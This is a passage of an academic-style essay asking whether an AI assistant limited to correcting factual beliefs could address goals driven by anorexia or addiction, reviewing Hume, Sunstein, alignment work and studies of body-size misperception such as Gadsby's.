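# Addiction and Eating-Disorder Goals: Factual Mistakes or Distorted Ends?

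## The rule and the beliefs a goal can rest on

AI assistants usually accept a user's goal and help with it. An assistant will help plan a wedding, for example, without asking whether the marriage is a good idea. The means-end-only rule turns this habit into a principle, under which an assistant may correct a user's factual beliefs but must leave the user's goals alone. It may tell the couple that they have the wrong opening hours for the registry office, but not whether they should marry.

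The rule causes a problem when a goal is symptom-driven, meaning that a person states and pursues it because of a disorder such as anorexia or addiction. A person who is starving may ask for help losing weight, or a person who quit a drug a year ago may ask for help using it again. An assistant that helps may do great harm, but under the rule it may not object to the goal itself. It could instead look for a factual mistake behind the goal. Perhaps the starving person believes that she is overweight, and the former user believes that the drug will feel as good as it once did. The assistant could then correct the belief, say nothing against the goal, and hope that the person drops it. But some of these goals may be distorted ends, meaning goals that a disorder produces and that would remain even if the person had every relevant fact right, and the rule gives the assistant no way to address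 those.

### Anorexia and addiction

Anorexia nervosa is an eating disorder that commonly begins in adolescence. Under the current American diagnostic manual's definition, given in *Recent developments in treatments for eating disorders* (2025), people with anorexia persistently eat too little for the body's needs, to the point of a significantly low weight. They are also intensely afraid of gaining weight, or keep acting in ways that prevent it, and they experience their own weight or shape in a disturbed way. *Anorexia Nervosa in U.S. Hispanic/Latino Populations* (2026) reports estimates that 0.1% to 3.6% of women and 0.1% to 0.3% of men have the illness at some point in life, and death rates from 1.2 to 15.9 times the expected rate. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2025) note in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Mortality in Patients With Anorexia Nervosa* that few psychiatric disorders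 have a higher death rate.

Unlike most people who are ill, many people with anorexia do not want to be rid of their illness, or not wholly. Clinicians therefore call the disorder egosyntonic, meaning that the person values it and feels it fits who she is. In *The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia*, Gregertsen, Mandy and Serpell (2017) reviewed the studies in which patients explained why. Patients spoke of security, control, and a way to keep painful feelings at a distance. In one Norwegian study, 27 of 36 women said that such benefits interfered with their wish to recover. Patients could also be bitter about the illness. When 18 of them wrote to their anorexia twice, once as a friend and once as an enemy, they described lost friends and empty promises in the enemy letters.

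Mulkerrin, Bamford and Serpell (2016), in *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?*, interviewed eight women in treatment and found the same division within individual patients. All eight said anorexia expressed principles they held, such as discipline and hard work, and seven also said it wrecked other things they cared about. The sample is tiny, and women who have accepted treatment may be more torn than those who have not. Still, a patient can evidently endorse the goal of losing weight while holding other goals that it ruins.

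Addiction is a condition in which a person keeps using a drug, drinking or gambling despite serious harm, and finds it very hard to stop. Unlike a patient with an eating disorder who stands by her wish to lose weight, many people with an addiction have resolved not to use, sometimes many times. When they ask for help using again, they are asking for something they had decided against. An assistant that follows the rule could arguably remind them of that resolution, since it is also their own goal. With the eating-disorder patient, the assistant would have to look harder for something she cares about that it could appeal to.

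### Why an assistant might leave goals alone

The rule is attractive because it lets an assistant be useful and truthful without judging how people should live. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes much the same distinction for governments. In *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism* (2013), he separates means paternalism, which accepts people's ends and helps people achieve them, from ends paternalism, which steers people towards ends that officials prefer. He compares means paternalism to a GPS, which supplies a route to the destination the driver has picked. Sunstein thinks a government that corrects people's mistakes about the risks of smoking respects their ends and may not be acting paternalistically.

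Sunstein has since applied the idea to AI. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2025) proposes "choice engines", AI systems that make up for people's biases and lack of information while leaving them a great deal of freedom to choose, on the ground that people care about different things. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) ties the same proposal to autonomy and dignity.

Medicine has a similar norm. Clinicians who assess whether a patient is capable of making a treatment decision are not supposed to decide which values are correct, a principle that *The ability to value* (2024) calls value neutrality. The paper also shows why this principle can be a problem, since patients with anorexia who refuse food often pass the standard assessments.

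### Hume's two cases

The rule has a precursor in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions," and by passions he meant desires and emotions generally. He argued that a thing can conflict with the truth only if it represents something, as a belief represents the world. Desires and emotions represent nothing, and a man's anger is no more about something else than his height is. So a desire can never be false, and any mistake must lie in a judgement that accompanies it.

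Hume finds two such mistakes. A desire may be founded on a false supposition, or the person may choose means that are insufficient for the end. For example, someone who wants a fruit for its taste stops wanting it once convinced that it tastes bad. Likewise, someone who wills an action only as a means becomes indifferent to it on learning that it does not work. Without either mistake, Hume holds, a desire is not contrary to reason, and this includes preferring "my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater". Someone with this preference knows which good is the lesser one and wants it anyway, and a distorted end would be a desire of this kind.

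The narrow reading of the means-end-only rule covers only insufficient means, so an assistant may correct only beliefs about which actions bring about the goal. The wide reading also covers false suppositions, so the assistant may correct any factual belief that the goal rests on. The rule's name suggests the narrow reading, but Hume's text favours the wide one. His first statement of the false-supposition case is oddly strict, because it refers to objects "which really do not exist", while the fruit does exist and the person is wrong about its taste. Hume clears this up in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later part of the *Treatise*, where he recognises only two errors, mistaking a disagreeable fruit for a delicious one and going the wrong way about getting it.

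Hume's logical claim, that a desire can be faulted only through a belief, is much safer than his psychological claim that the desire ends when the belief does. He says that once we see the falsehood, our passions yield "without any opposition". The two claims are easy to confuse when the desire is for fruit. But nothing in the argument shows that a wish to starve or to use heroin behaves like a wish for fruit, and Hume himself grants a few paragraphs later that people often knowingly act against their interest.

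### Four kinds of belief

A goal can rest on different kinds of belief, and the two readings treat them differently. One example is someone who wants to move to the seaside.

| Kind of belief | Behind the wish to move | Behind a symptom-driven goal | Who may correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about means: which actions bring about the goal | "An estate agent will find me a house fastest" | "This herbal tea melts fat" | An assistant on either reading |
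| Situational belief: how things now stand, so that the goal seems called for | "My street has become dangerous" | "I am overweight" | An assistant on the wide reading |
| Forecast: how an outcome will feel or what it will bring | "I will be happier by the sea" | "Using again will feel as good as it used to" | An assistant on the wide reading |
| Belief about what is worth having | "A quiet life is better than a busy one" | "Being thin matters more than my health" | Disputed |

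If crime in the street has fallen, there may no longer be a reason to move, even though nobody has argued against living by the seaside. Under the wide reading, correcting factual beliefs is meant to have the same effect in anorexia.

The narrow reading covers only beliefs about how to achieve a goal, so it excludes "I am overweight," a belief about how things are that makes losing weight seem like the thing to do. Suppose a severely underweight woman asks for help losing more weight and correctly believes that eating less will do it. On the narrow reading, the assistant has nothing to correct. The result is worse if she is relying on a weight-loss tea that doesn't work. The assistant may then tell her so, but that correction alone leaves her better informed about how to harm herself.

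The narrow reading would let the assistant object if her real goal were a healthy weight and losing weight were her mistaken means to it. But any goal can be redescribed this way, as a means to a further one. Sunstein saw this difficulty in his own distinction. If someone's end is for life to go well, every intervention concerns means; if the end is "To smoke this cigarette right now!", hardly any does. He adds that a person may want the cigarette now and later wish not to have smoked it, and concludes that in such cases it may be best to skip the means-or-ends question and look at the person's welfare over time. An assistant that follows the means-end-only rule cannot take that advice, because the rule forbids weighing someone's welfare against their stated goal. It should therefore take the goal as the user states it, but then the narrow reading does not cover the belief that matters most,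 so only the wide reading has a chance of working.

But the wide reading has to stop at beliefs about what is worth having. "People will respect me more if I am thin" is a prediction that evidence can support or undermine. "Respect is worth ruining my health for" looks like an end phrased as a belief. Much of what people say mixes the two. Someone who says she would be a failure if she gained weight is partly predicting how others would treat her and partly expressing the standard by which she judges herself.

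Philosophers disagree about whether a belief of this kind can be false in the way a belief about a street can. As *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) explains, Kant, Derek Parfit and others hold that we can also use reason to judge which ends are valid, so a person who gives up health and friendships to devote a whole life to counting blades of grass is being irrational. Others deny that rationality applies to ends at all, and those who think it does agree on little about which ends it requires. If Parfit's side is right and the wide reading covers every false belief, an assistant could "correct" any goal it thought worthless, and the rule would forbid nothing. Restricting the wide reading to factual beliefs avoids this, and it also means the rule gives the assistant no grounds to object if someone who understands the facts values thinness above life.

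### Informed preferences in AI

Researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want or ought to want, have usually asked which of a person's preferences should count. One candidate Gabriel considers is the informed preference, where the system does what the person would want if rational and informed. This is close to the wide reading but differs in who revises the goal. A system that follows informed preferences may act on what the user would want, even if the user now wants something else, whereas an assistant under the means-end-only rule tells the user the facts and then works with whatever goal the user still has.

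Gabriel lists addiction among the reasons people prefer things that harm them, and does not think that information would always correct such preferences. Following Hume, Gabriel argues that a fully informed person could still have any goal, including self-harm, so the system's actions may need further limits. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise distinguishes harmful preferences from misinformed ones.

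Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, come nearer to a rule. They propose several constraints on how an AI system may change a person over time, and one of them, "epistemic integrity", concerns the beliefs that feed into preferences. Write $b_t$ for such a belief at time $t$ and $\mathcal{E}(b_t)$ for its error against the evidence. The constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})] \leq \mathcal{E}(b_t),$$

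so that, on average, dealing with the system must not leave the person more mistaken than before. Where the evidence is reliable the system may also reduce the error. Kanwal and Tran confine this to "factual error, not moral disagreement", which is the same fence again. They report from their own earlier research that students' educational preferences changed when someone corrected the folk theories behind them. For addiction they expect to need more. Another of their constraints limits how far a system may shift preferences away from where they would have gone without it, and they concede that this is a poor baseline when the existing course is itself an addiction.

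An AI could also ask the user what they would want if the belief were false. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) calls this a genuine but partial improvement, because a person's existing convictions can influence the answer. That problem seems especially relevant to a woman who is certain that she is overweight and has to imagine that she is not. Goals and beliefs are hard to separate even without a disorder. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, notes that the goals people give to AI systems often mix what they want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. It gives a simple example in which slightly confusing the two makes a system go badly wrong.

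The closest match to the means-end-only rule is a pair of tests in *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), which scored 20 language models on six ways of supporting a user's agency, with 500 simulated queries for each. One test rewarded models for correcting misinformation that the user had not asked about. The other rewarded them for going along with a user's odd values, such as a fondness for palindromic numbers that would cost the user money, instead of steering the user back to the money. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at leaving values alone. Sturgeon and colleagues deliberately avoided values that would conflict with established legal or corporate policies, so a high score on the second test shows that a model respects harmless eccentricity but is little evidence of how it would treat a user who wants to starve.

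A search found nobody who defends the means-end-only rule in exactly this form. Several people have come close, and the rule is simple enough to test easily. On the wide reading, its success with anorexia and addiction depends on whether a false belief lies behind these goals, whether that belief sustains the goal or merely accompanies it, and whether an assistant can correct it. Hume's fruit example cannot settle these factual questions.

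## Anorexia as a mistake about one's own body

If anorexia rests on a false belief, the obvious candidate is "I am overweight". The wish not to be overweight is ordinary, and a woman who has it and wrongly believes she is too large has a reason to lose weight, even if she is starving. The philosopher Stephen Gadsby has developed this explanation over several papers. In *The Rationality of Eating Disorders*, he also claims that patients often have good grounds for the false belief.

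If he is right, the wide reading would let an assistant that follows the means-end-only rule correct this belief. Correction looks most promising for patients who are already thinner than they want to be. Gadsby's *Anorexia Nervosa, Body Dissatisfaction, and Problematic Beliefs* cites a study by Moscone and colleagues, who asked patients to pick the body they would like to have from silhouettes of different sizes. Many were already thinner than the body they picked. An assistant could tell such a patient that she is already at least as thin as she wants to be, without criticizing her ideal.

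Gadsby's argument about body size applies only to patients who are already thinner than their own ideal and do not know it. Some patients with anorexia never think they are too large, and others have an ideal so thin that they really have not reached it. He also thinks that many patients value thinness above almost everything else, which the wide reading does not change.

### From the body model to "feeling fat"

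People with their eyes closed can tell roughly where their limbs are and where their bodies end. This sense, proprioception, relies on receptors in the skin, muscles, tendons and joints. The receptors do not register how wide a waist is, so the brain has to combine their signals with what researchers call the body model, which is stored information about the body's size and shape. If the body model is too large, the person will feel that her body extends further than it does.

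Gadsby thinks that patients often mean this when they say they "feel fat". The complaint is common. Linardon and colleagues studied 123 people with anorexia and 51 with bulimia, an eating disorder that involves repeated binges, and Gadsby reports that 54% of them had felt fat on every one of the previous 28 days. That figure combines the two disorders, and the questionnaire item behind it recorded only the number of days on which people felt fat, so it doesn't show what the feeling is like.

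Most clinicians believe that patients who say they feel fat are mislabelling something else, such as boredom, low mood, fullness or sweatiness. If so, the belief "I am fat" is unfounded, since being bored is no evidence about the size of one's body. Gadsby replies that patients describe the feeling too concretely for it to be something like mislabelled boredom. When he asked a woman who had once had anorexia what the feeling was like, she held her hands five centimetres in front of her abdomen to show where her body had seemed to end.

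He also points out that illusions of body size are easy to produce. A thumb hit by a hammer feels swollen, and a local anaesthetic can change how large a body part feels. In the phantom nose illusion, an experimenter taps a blindfolded person's nose while using that person's finger to tap the nose of someone sitting in front. Some people then feel their own nose stretching across the gap. People with Alice in Wonderland syndrome, which often accompanies migraine, feel their whole body grow or shrink.

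This makes it plausible that some patients literally feel larger than they are. But a conversation with one former patient and a handful of quotations cannot show how many of Linardon's 54% misperceive their bodies and how many are describing a mood.

### Walking through doorways

A test that does not require patients to describe anything would help, and walking through a gap is a good candidate. A person who does it without bumping into the sides must be using some information about how wide she is. Healthy people start to turn their shoulders when an opening is narrower than about 1.3 times their shoulder width.

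Keizer, Smeets and colleagues (2013), in *Too Fat to Fit through the Door*, had 19 patients and 20 healthy students walk between two movable partitions. The gap ranged from 0.9 to 2 times each woman's shoulder width, in 12 steps, and she walked through each width three times. The researchers told participants that the study was about memory for patterns felt with the fingers, and gave them patterns to remember as they walked. Nobody guessed the real purpose. The deception matters because a woman who thinks "I am fat, so I had better turn" would be acting on her belief, and the experiment was meant to detect something less deliberate.

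The measure was the ratio $A/S$, where $A$ is the widest opening at which a woman turned on at least two of three attempts and $S$ is her shoulder width. The ratio averaged 1.40 for patients and 1.25 for controls, which means that patients, on average, began turning when the opening was 40% wider than their shoulders.

Part of this difference may arise because the patients had narrower shoulders, since the openings at which the two groups began to turn did not differ significantly in absolute width. The patients may have been moving as if they still had the bodies they had before losing weight. Keizer and colleagues doubt this explanation because six patients who had regained weight in treatment and no longer met the criteria for anorexia still turned at an average ratio of 1.43. Six is a small sample, but which explanation is right may not matter for Gadsby's purposes, since an out-of-date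 body model would mislead a patient just as a distorted one would.

Another of Keizer and colleagues' results fits Gadsby's account less well. They also asked each woman to draw a line as long as her shoulders were wide. Patients overestimated by 28% on average and controls by 11%. If a single oversized body model caused both errors, the women who drew the longest lines should have turned at the widest openings. But the two measures did not correlate significantly, and among patients the correlation was, if anything, negative ($r = -0.35$). A sample of 19 could easily miss a modest link. Still, Gadsby needs the oversized body that guides a patient through a doorway to be the same one she feels or believes herself to have, and nobody has shown that it is.

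Patients might also just be more cautious about gaps. Guardia, Conversy and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining One's Own and Someone Else's Body Actions*, checked something close to this. They projected door-like openings of 51 widths onto a wall and asked 25 patients and 25 controls to imagine walking through without turning sideways. Each woman then made the same judgement for the experimenter, who stood beside her. For each person the researchers fitted a curve to the answers,

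$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(c-a)}},$$

where $a$ is the width of the opening, $c$ is the width at which she says yes half the time, and $k$ (a negative number here) sets how sharply her answers change around that point. Dividing $c$ by the shoulder width of whoever was to walk through gives a ratio comparable to Keizer's.

When judging for themselves, patients wanted an opening 32% wider than their shoulders, while controls wanted one 11% wider. When both groups judged for the experimenter, the figures were 23% and 14%, and the difference was not significant. The curves were about equally steep in both groups, so patients could tell one width from another about as well as controls could. Their error was mostly, but not wholly, about their own bodies. Guardia and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because the experimenter was probably closer in size to the controls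 than to the patients. A fair test would have had patients judge for someone as thin as themselves, but that person would probably have been another patient, which the researchers considered ethically problematic.

Disliking one's body might also produce these results without any faulty body model. Guardia and colleagues found that women who worried more about their shape gave wider ratios ($\rho = 0.55$), but they calculated this correlation across patients and controls together, so it partly reflects the difference between the groups. Glashouwer, Meulman and de Jong (2019), in *Negative Body Image Is Not Related to Spontaneous Body-Scaled Motoric Behavior*, studied 62 women of healthy weight and found no relation between negative body image and the point at which they turned. This supports Gadsby's account, because it suggests that patients do not turn early merely because they dislike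 how they look.

The basic finding has held up. *Painfully thin but locked inside a fatter body* compared real and imagined walking in the same patients. Gadsby cites it and a later experiment by Beckmann and colleagues as showing again that patients turn as if they were wider. The samples in Keizer's and Guardia's studies are small, but people with anorexia probably do move, and judge their movements, as if their bodies were larger than they are.

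### What patients see and what they report

The oldest evidence for a false belief comes from body size estimation tasks, in which a patient typically picks the body that matches hers from a line-up. Gadsby, citing a review of such studies by Mölbert and colleagues, says that people with eating disorders consistently pick bodies much larger than their own. He treats the choice as a sign of what they believe, since a person who says a body matches hers presumably thinks it does.

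Gadsby grants that a woman with anorexia might point at a larger figure for reasons other than misperceiving her body. She might be giving the answer she thinks the experimenter expects, or expressing disgust with her body. In *Testing visual self-misperception in anorexia nervosa using a symmetrical body size estimation paradigm*, Gadsby, Zopf and colleagues used two mirror-image tasks to separate what people see from a tendency to answer "large". They tested 14 women with anorexia and 40 without an eating disorder. In one task, a woman looked at a photograph of her body and adjusted a rectangle to match its width. In the other, the rectangle stayed fixed and she adjusted the photograph.

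A little algebra shows why this works. Suppose a woman sees her photographed body as $m$ times its true width, and also exaggerates her width by a factor of $b$ in her answers, whatever she sees. Given a photograph of width $W$, she will set the rectangle to $bmW$. Given a rectangle of width $R$, she will set the photograph to $(b/m)R$. If only her vision is distorted, then $b = 1$ and $m > 1$, and she should make the photograph too narrow in the second task, because a narrow picture of her already looks wide enough.

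Neither group did that. Both overestimated in the first task, and in the second the women with anorexia made their photographs significantly wider than the rectangle. On this simple model, $b$ must then be larger than $m$, so the tendency to answer "large" outweighed any visual error. Gadsby and colleagues conclude that misperception cannot be the whole explanation and that response bias plays a substantial part. With 14 patients, the size of that part is uncertain. Response bias is also compatible with a false belief that doesn't come from vision alone, since a woman convinced that she is large may answer accordingly whatever she sees.

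Virtual reality allows more lifelike tests. Mölbert, Thaler and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing body image in anorexia nervosa using biometric self-avatars in virtual reality*, scanned women's bodies, built an avatar of each woman, and altered the avatars to simulate weight gain and loss. Patients judged their own size much as healthy women did, and the researchers concluded that patients had distorted attitudes to their bodies but not distorted visual estimates of them. In a similar experiment, described in *Characterizing Body Image Distortion and Bodily Self-Plasticity in Anorexia Nervosa*, patients and controls both judged their real size accurately, but patients wanted a thinner body.

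Cornelissen, McCarty and colleagues (2017), in *Body size estimation in women with anorexia nervosa and healthy controls*, found the opposite with much the same technology. They made avatars of 15 women in treatment with symptoms of anorexia and 15 healthy women. The healthy women judged their size accurately, while the women in treatment overestimated theirs. The overestimate grew steeply with the women's own body mass. This is odd if the mistake drives the illness, because it implies that the thinnest women, who had pursued thinness furthest, were the least mistaken.

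An older experiment may help explain why results conflict. As Guardia and colleagues describe it, Smeets and colleagues showed patients and two comparison groups, one of them thin, pictures of their own and another person's body. All the groups were equally good at detecting differences in size. Smeets and colleagues concluded that the distortion probably arises when a patient reconstructs her body in her mind rather than when she looks at a picture of it. If they are right, a task that has her compare herself with a figure from memory should produce more error than one that is like looking in a mirror. But this does not explain Cornelissen's result, since that study also used personal avatars.

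Gadsby can accept much of this. In the paper on rationality he notes that strong evidence for visual misperception is lacking, and he bases his argument on how large patients feel. A patient may see in the mirror that she is thin and still feel large. But his account of belief faces a difficulty, because if picking an oversized silhouette is evidence that a patient believes she is large, picking an accurate avatar should be evidence that she believes she is thin. The patients in *Characterizing Body Image Distortion* also seem to differ from Moscone's. They knew how large they were and wanted to be smaller, so an assistant that told them their true size would tell them nothing new.

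### Why telling her does so little

Suppose, though, that a patient feels larger than she is and believes what she feels. Family, friends and doctors have usually told her many times that she is wrong. Gadsby's main aim is to show that her refusal to believe them is often not irrational, even though it looks that way.

People have good reason to trust proprioception, because it is seldom badly wrong. They reject it when it conveys something absurd, so nobody in the phantom nose experiment concludes that their nose has grown a metre. But a waist slightly wider than the real one is believable, and Gadsby thinks it reasonable to accept a believable sensation from a sense that is usually reliable. His defence is weaker for patients who feel their thighs expand as they eat, because that is not believable and some of them say they know it cannot be happening.

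Besides how the body feels, Gadsby's list of misleading evidence includes judgements about what the body can do, such as whether it will fit into a chair or a garment, and comparisons with other people. He quotes a patient whose friend, also with anorexia, had the same height and weight, yet each felt far larger than the other. Gadsby suggests that these small, unmemorable impressions gradually shift the belief over months, much as someone comes to think they are less fit than they used to be without recalling when they noticed. This would explain why patients often cannot say why they hold the belief, though he calls the idea speculative.

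Another person's word is weak evidence against all this. A patient can feel her body from the inside, and her doctor cannot inspect that evidence. Some patients cite this feeling when people challenge them. One told O'Connell and colleagues, "I can feel my body … it just feels big." Most people would also cite what they feel if a stranger told them they did not have a headache. Unlike a headache, a body's size is something others can measure, and scales and clothes sizes provide objective evidence of it. Still, the feeling comes back many times a day, while many patients avoid mirrors or look only at the parts they dislike.

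An AI assistant is in a worse position than the doctor because it usually cannot see the user and knows her size only from what she types. If it tells her that she is not overweight, it is inferring this from her own numbers, and she has already heard it from people who could see her.

Gadsby proposes giving patients a reason to distrust how their bodies feel, by explaining what the body model is and how it can go wrong. Patients normally have no such reason, whereas people at a magic show stop believing their eyes because they have learned that appearances there are unreliable. Under the wide reading, an assistant could offer this explanation. Telling a patient why she feels large is less insulting than telling her that she isn't, and possibly more persuasive. But Gadsby expects the belief to remain hard to shift for as long as the faulty model keeps producing the feeling.

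Some patients come to doubt the belief without such help. Gadsby, in *Delusions in Anorexia Nervosa*, reports that patients vary widely in how firmly they hold it. Some are certain, and explain a low reading by saying that the scales must be broken or that their bones are unusually light. Others see that their belief doesn't make sense. After years of illness, many say that they no longer know what they look like. He regards this suspension of judgement as a rational response to a lot of conflicting evidence, and as a sign that patients were taking in that evidence all along.

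If Gadsby is right, testimony can work, but slowly. The same observation also raises a problem for the view that the false belief drives the illness. A patient who has suspended judgement no longer believes that she is overweight. On a simple account in which belief and desire together produce the behaviour, her pursuit of weight loss should then weaken, but Gadsby gives no evidence that it does. Perhaps doubt is enough to keep it going, since someone who dreads being overweight and cannot tell whether she is may decide to keep losing weight to be safe.

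### When the desire protects the belief

A misleading experience may not be enough to produce the belief that one is overweight. *Self-Deception and the Second Factor* (Gadsby, 2018) cites a study in which about half of the healthy comparison group had spontaneous mental images of an overweight body. As far as anyone knows, these people did not come to believe that they were overweight, which leaves open why patients do.

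Researchers who study delusions have encountered this gap before. A person with Capgras delusion believes that an impostor has replaced someone they love. One explanation is that the loved one's face no longer produces the usual feeling of familiarity. But people with a certain kind of frontal brain damage also lack the bodily response to familiar faces, and they do not suspect impostors. Many researchers therefore hold that a delusion needs both an odd experience that supplies the idea and a second factor that makes the person keep it. Gadsby proposed that in anorexia the second factor is the patient's desire not to be, or be seen as, overweight.

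The desire would work by biasing how she handles evidence. Patients check the parts of their bodies they are unhappy with and compare themselves mostly with people they think are thinner. Eye-tracking studies show that their gaze goes to the parts they consider ugly. They also read ambiguous remarks in the worst way, hearing "you're looking healthy" as "you're getting fat". Some told researchers that they deliberately sought out such evidence to keep up their resolve. This is a strange sort of self-deception, since people usually deceive themselves into believing what they want to be true. The philosopher Alfred Mele calls the reverse case "twisted", and gives the example of a jealous husband who wants his wife to be faithful but convinces himself that she isn't.

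Mele's explanation is that people try hardest to avoid the mistakes that would cost them most. The husband would rather suspect a faithful wife than trust an unfaithful one and lose her. Likewise, a patient who wrongly thinks she is too large suffers needless distress, but if she wrongly thought she was thin enough, she might relax and become what she dreads. Let $C_1$ be the cost to her of wrongly believing that she has reached her ideal size, $C_2$ the cost of wrongly believing that she has not, and $p$ the probability, on her evidence, that she has. If she wants to keep the expected cost of error down, she should accept that she has reached it only when $(1-p)C_1 < pC_2$, that is, when

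$$p > \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}.$$

If the first mistake seems nine times as bad as the second, she will need to be more than 90% sure. Gadsby doesn't use this inequality, and the biases he describes affect $p$ itself as well as the level of proof she demands. Under the means-end-only rule, an assistant may give her evidence that raises $p$, but it may not try to change $C_1$, which is high because of her goal.

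Varga and Steglich-Petersen, in *On the roles of false belief and recalcitrant fear in anorexia nervosa*, doubt this account of the belief's harms and benefits. Believing that she is fat must be agonising for a patient who dreads being fat, as believing that a spider is near is for someone with a phobia of spiders, whereas on most theories self-deception relieves anxiety. The belief also would not reliably keep her losing weight, because she might give up and accept her size. If its purpose is to keep her vigilant, she could stay vigilant with less distress by making no judgement about her size. They add that this explanation requires the patient to reason rather intricately about how her beliefs will affect her behaviour.

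Gadsby already answered the last point in his 2018 paper. He says that much of the biasing could be automatic, in which case the patient need not reason about it at all. The objection about resignation is also probably weaker than it looks, since patients whose belief led them to accept their size would presumably not stay ill for long, and researchers would not be studying them. The point about withholding judgement is harder to dismiss. Gadsby's own long-term patients seem to withhold judgement, and by Varga and Steglich-Petersen's reasoning this could serve the goal as well as the false belief did. Gadsby conceded that someone needed to measure how bad each mistake would be, and suggested asking patients to rate them.

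Varga and Steglich-Petersen do not regard these objections as decisive. Their broader objection is that some patients know they are not overweight and carry on regardless. They propose that fear drives the behaviour directly, and they suspect that false beliefs are relatively rare. Gadsby replies in his later paper that many patients say they are larger than they are. These patients might be misreporting, he argues, but so might the patients who say they know they are not overweight, and without evidence of large-scale misreporting, researchers should take people at their word. This is a fair reply to the claim that false beliefs are rare, but it relies on the same size-estimation research that the virtual-reality studies have put in doubt, and it leaves open what role the belief plays in the patients who have it.

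*Causal Connections Between Anorexia Nervosa and Delusional Beliefs* (2024) sets out how the two might be related. A delusional belief might help to start the illness, result from it, or be a by-product that causes nothing. It might also help to sustain the illness, perhaps while the illness sustains the belief in return. Correcting a by-product would not affect the illness. Correcting a belief that only helped to start the illness might not help either, if something else now sustains it.

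In Gadsby's two-factor account, the desire protects the belief, and the belief gives the patient reason to act on the desire. Weakening either one could in principle weaken the other, so on this account correcting the belief could do some good. But the rule lets an assistant work on only the belief. The patient would still dread being overweight, and she would go on checking, comparing, and hearing "healthy" as "fat", which would give her new evidence against whatever the assistant had persuaded her of.

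## Anorexia as fear or as a changed value

Some people with anorexia know how thin they are. Varga and Steglich-Petersen quote a patient who says, "Deep down I know that I cannot be fat," and who has stopped trusting the senses that keep suggesting otherwise. Another patient, Johanna, reasons that her clothes would not fit if she were as large as she seems to herself. Knowing this has not cured either woman. An assistant that follows the means-end-only rule could tell them that they are not overweight, which they already know.

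There are two main ways to explain such patients. One is that fear of gaining weight keeps them starving themselves, whatever they believe about their size. The other is that the illness has changed what they care about, so being thin now matters more to them than being well.

### A fear that survives the facts

People can be sure that flying is safe and still be terrified on a plane. Philosophers call such an emotion recalcitrant because it persists despite conflicting with what the person believes. Varga and Steglich-Petersen think the fear of gaining weight in anorexia is recalcitrant. They note that, according to the American diagnostic manual, losing weight usually does not relieve the fear, which may even grow as weight falls.

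Varga and Steglich-Petersen take their account of how fear could replace belief from the philosopher Michael Brady. On his view, an emotion inclines a person both to accept a picture of her situation and to act on it. She may resist the first inclination but give in to the second. A frightened passenger can reject the thought that the plane will crash and still grip the armrest. Likewise, a patient can reject the thought that she is fat and still be unable to eat when fear overwhelms her self-control. Varga and Steglich-Petersen call this the direct pathway. They also allow an indirect one, in which fear fixes the patient's attention on the parts of her body she dislikes, so that she comes to experience herself as larger and then forms a false belief.

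To explain the fear, they draw on a 2004 paper by Michael Strober, who speculated that people with anorexia inherit a tendency to learn fears readily and to avoid what they fear. In a society already uneasy about weight, such a person might develop something like a phobia of it.

The fear model also explains some behaviour that makes little sense as a way of losing weight. Many patients have strict rituals around meals that have almost no effect on their weight. If patients performed these rituals to become thinner, they would have to believe, wrongly, that the rituals work. Varga and Steglich-Petersen find it more plausible that the rituals calm the fear, and that many patients know this is all the rituals do. If so, an assistant that told a user a ritual does not affect weight would be correcting a belief the user does not hold.

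### The puzzle of insight

Varga and Steglich-Petersen's second argument concerns insight, a patient's recognition that a disorder-related thought is false or irrational. They adapt it from Taylor's work on obsessive-compulsive disorder. A patient with good insight may keep having the thought "I am fat" while recognising that it is false and that it is irrational of her to have it. This raises the question of what sort of mental state the thought could be.

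If her thought that she is overweight is a belief, it can be irrational. But then she cannot recognise that it is false, because recognising something means knowing it, and nobody can know that a claim is false while believing it. Treating the thought as a doubt does not help, since she cannot know that she is not overweight while undecided about it.

Perhaps, then, the thought is only a mental image, or what the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls an alief, an automatic reaction that can conflict with belief. A visitor to the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon may believe that it is safe and still react as if about to fall. A patient could have an image or an alief of being fat while knowing that she isn't. But on the usual view, images and aliefs cannot be irrational, so she could not recognise hers as irrational. Fear, by contrast, can be irrational, and a person can feel it while knowing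 that the danger is not real.

This argument depends on a strict notion of recognition. Varga and Steglich-Petersen grant that someone might be able to believe something while also believing it is false, but they rule out believing it while knowing it is false. If insight can fall short of knowledge, a patient might have contradictory beliefs. She might also go back and forth, believing one thing when she looks at her clothes and another when she sits down to eat.

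A more serious gap is that Johanna's insight may not conflict with her fear. She knows that she is not fat, but on the fear model, her fear represents being or becoming overweight as dangerous. The conflicting insight would be that gaining weight is not dangerous, and she could know that she is not fat without believing this. If she thinks that gaining weight would be a catastrophe, her fear agrees with her beliefs and is not recalcitrant.

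This matters for the wide reading of the rule, because "gaining weight would be a catastrophe" is partly a forecast. White (2025), in *Too Much or Not Enough*, a thesis on English court cases about anorexia, describes patients who start from the true beliefs that food contains calories and that calories carry some risk of obesity, and conclude that eating will make them fat. An assistant may correct that conclusion. If Varga and Steglich-Petersen are right, the fear will persist after the correction, as a fear of flying usually persists after someone learns the accident statistics. But the patients they quote do not show this, because the accurate belief those patients held was about their size, not about what eating would do to them.

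### Whether one explanation must fit every patient

Defenders of the false-belief view can best reply that patients differ. Gadsby takes what he calls a piecemeal approach, where he explains the false belief in the patients who have it and treats this as explaining one part of the illness.

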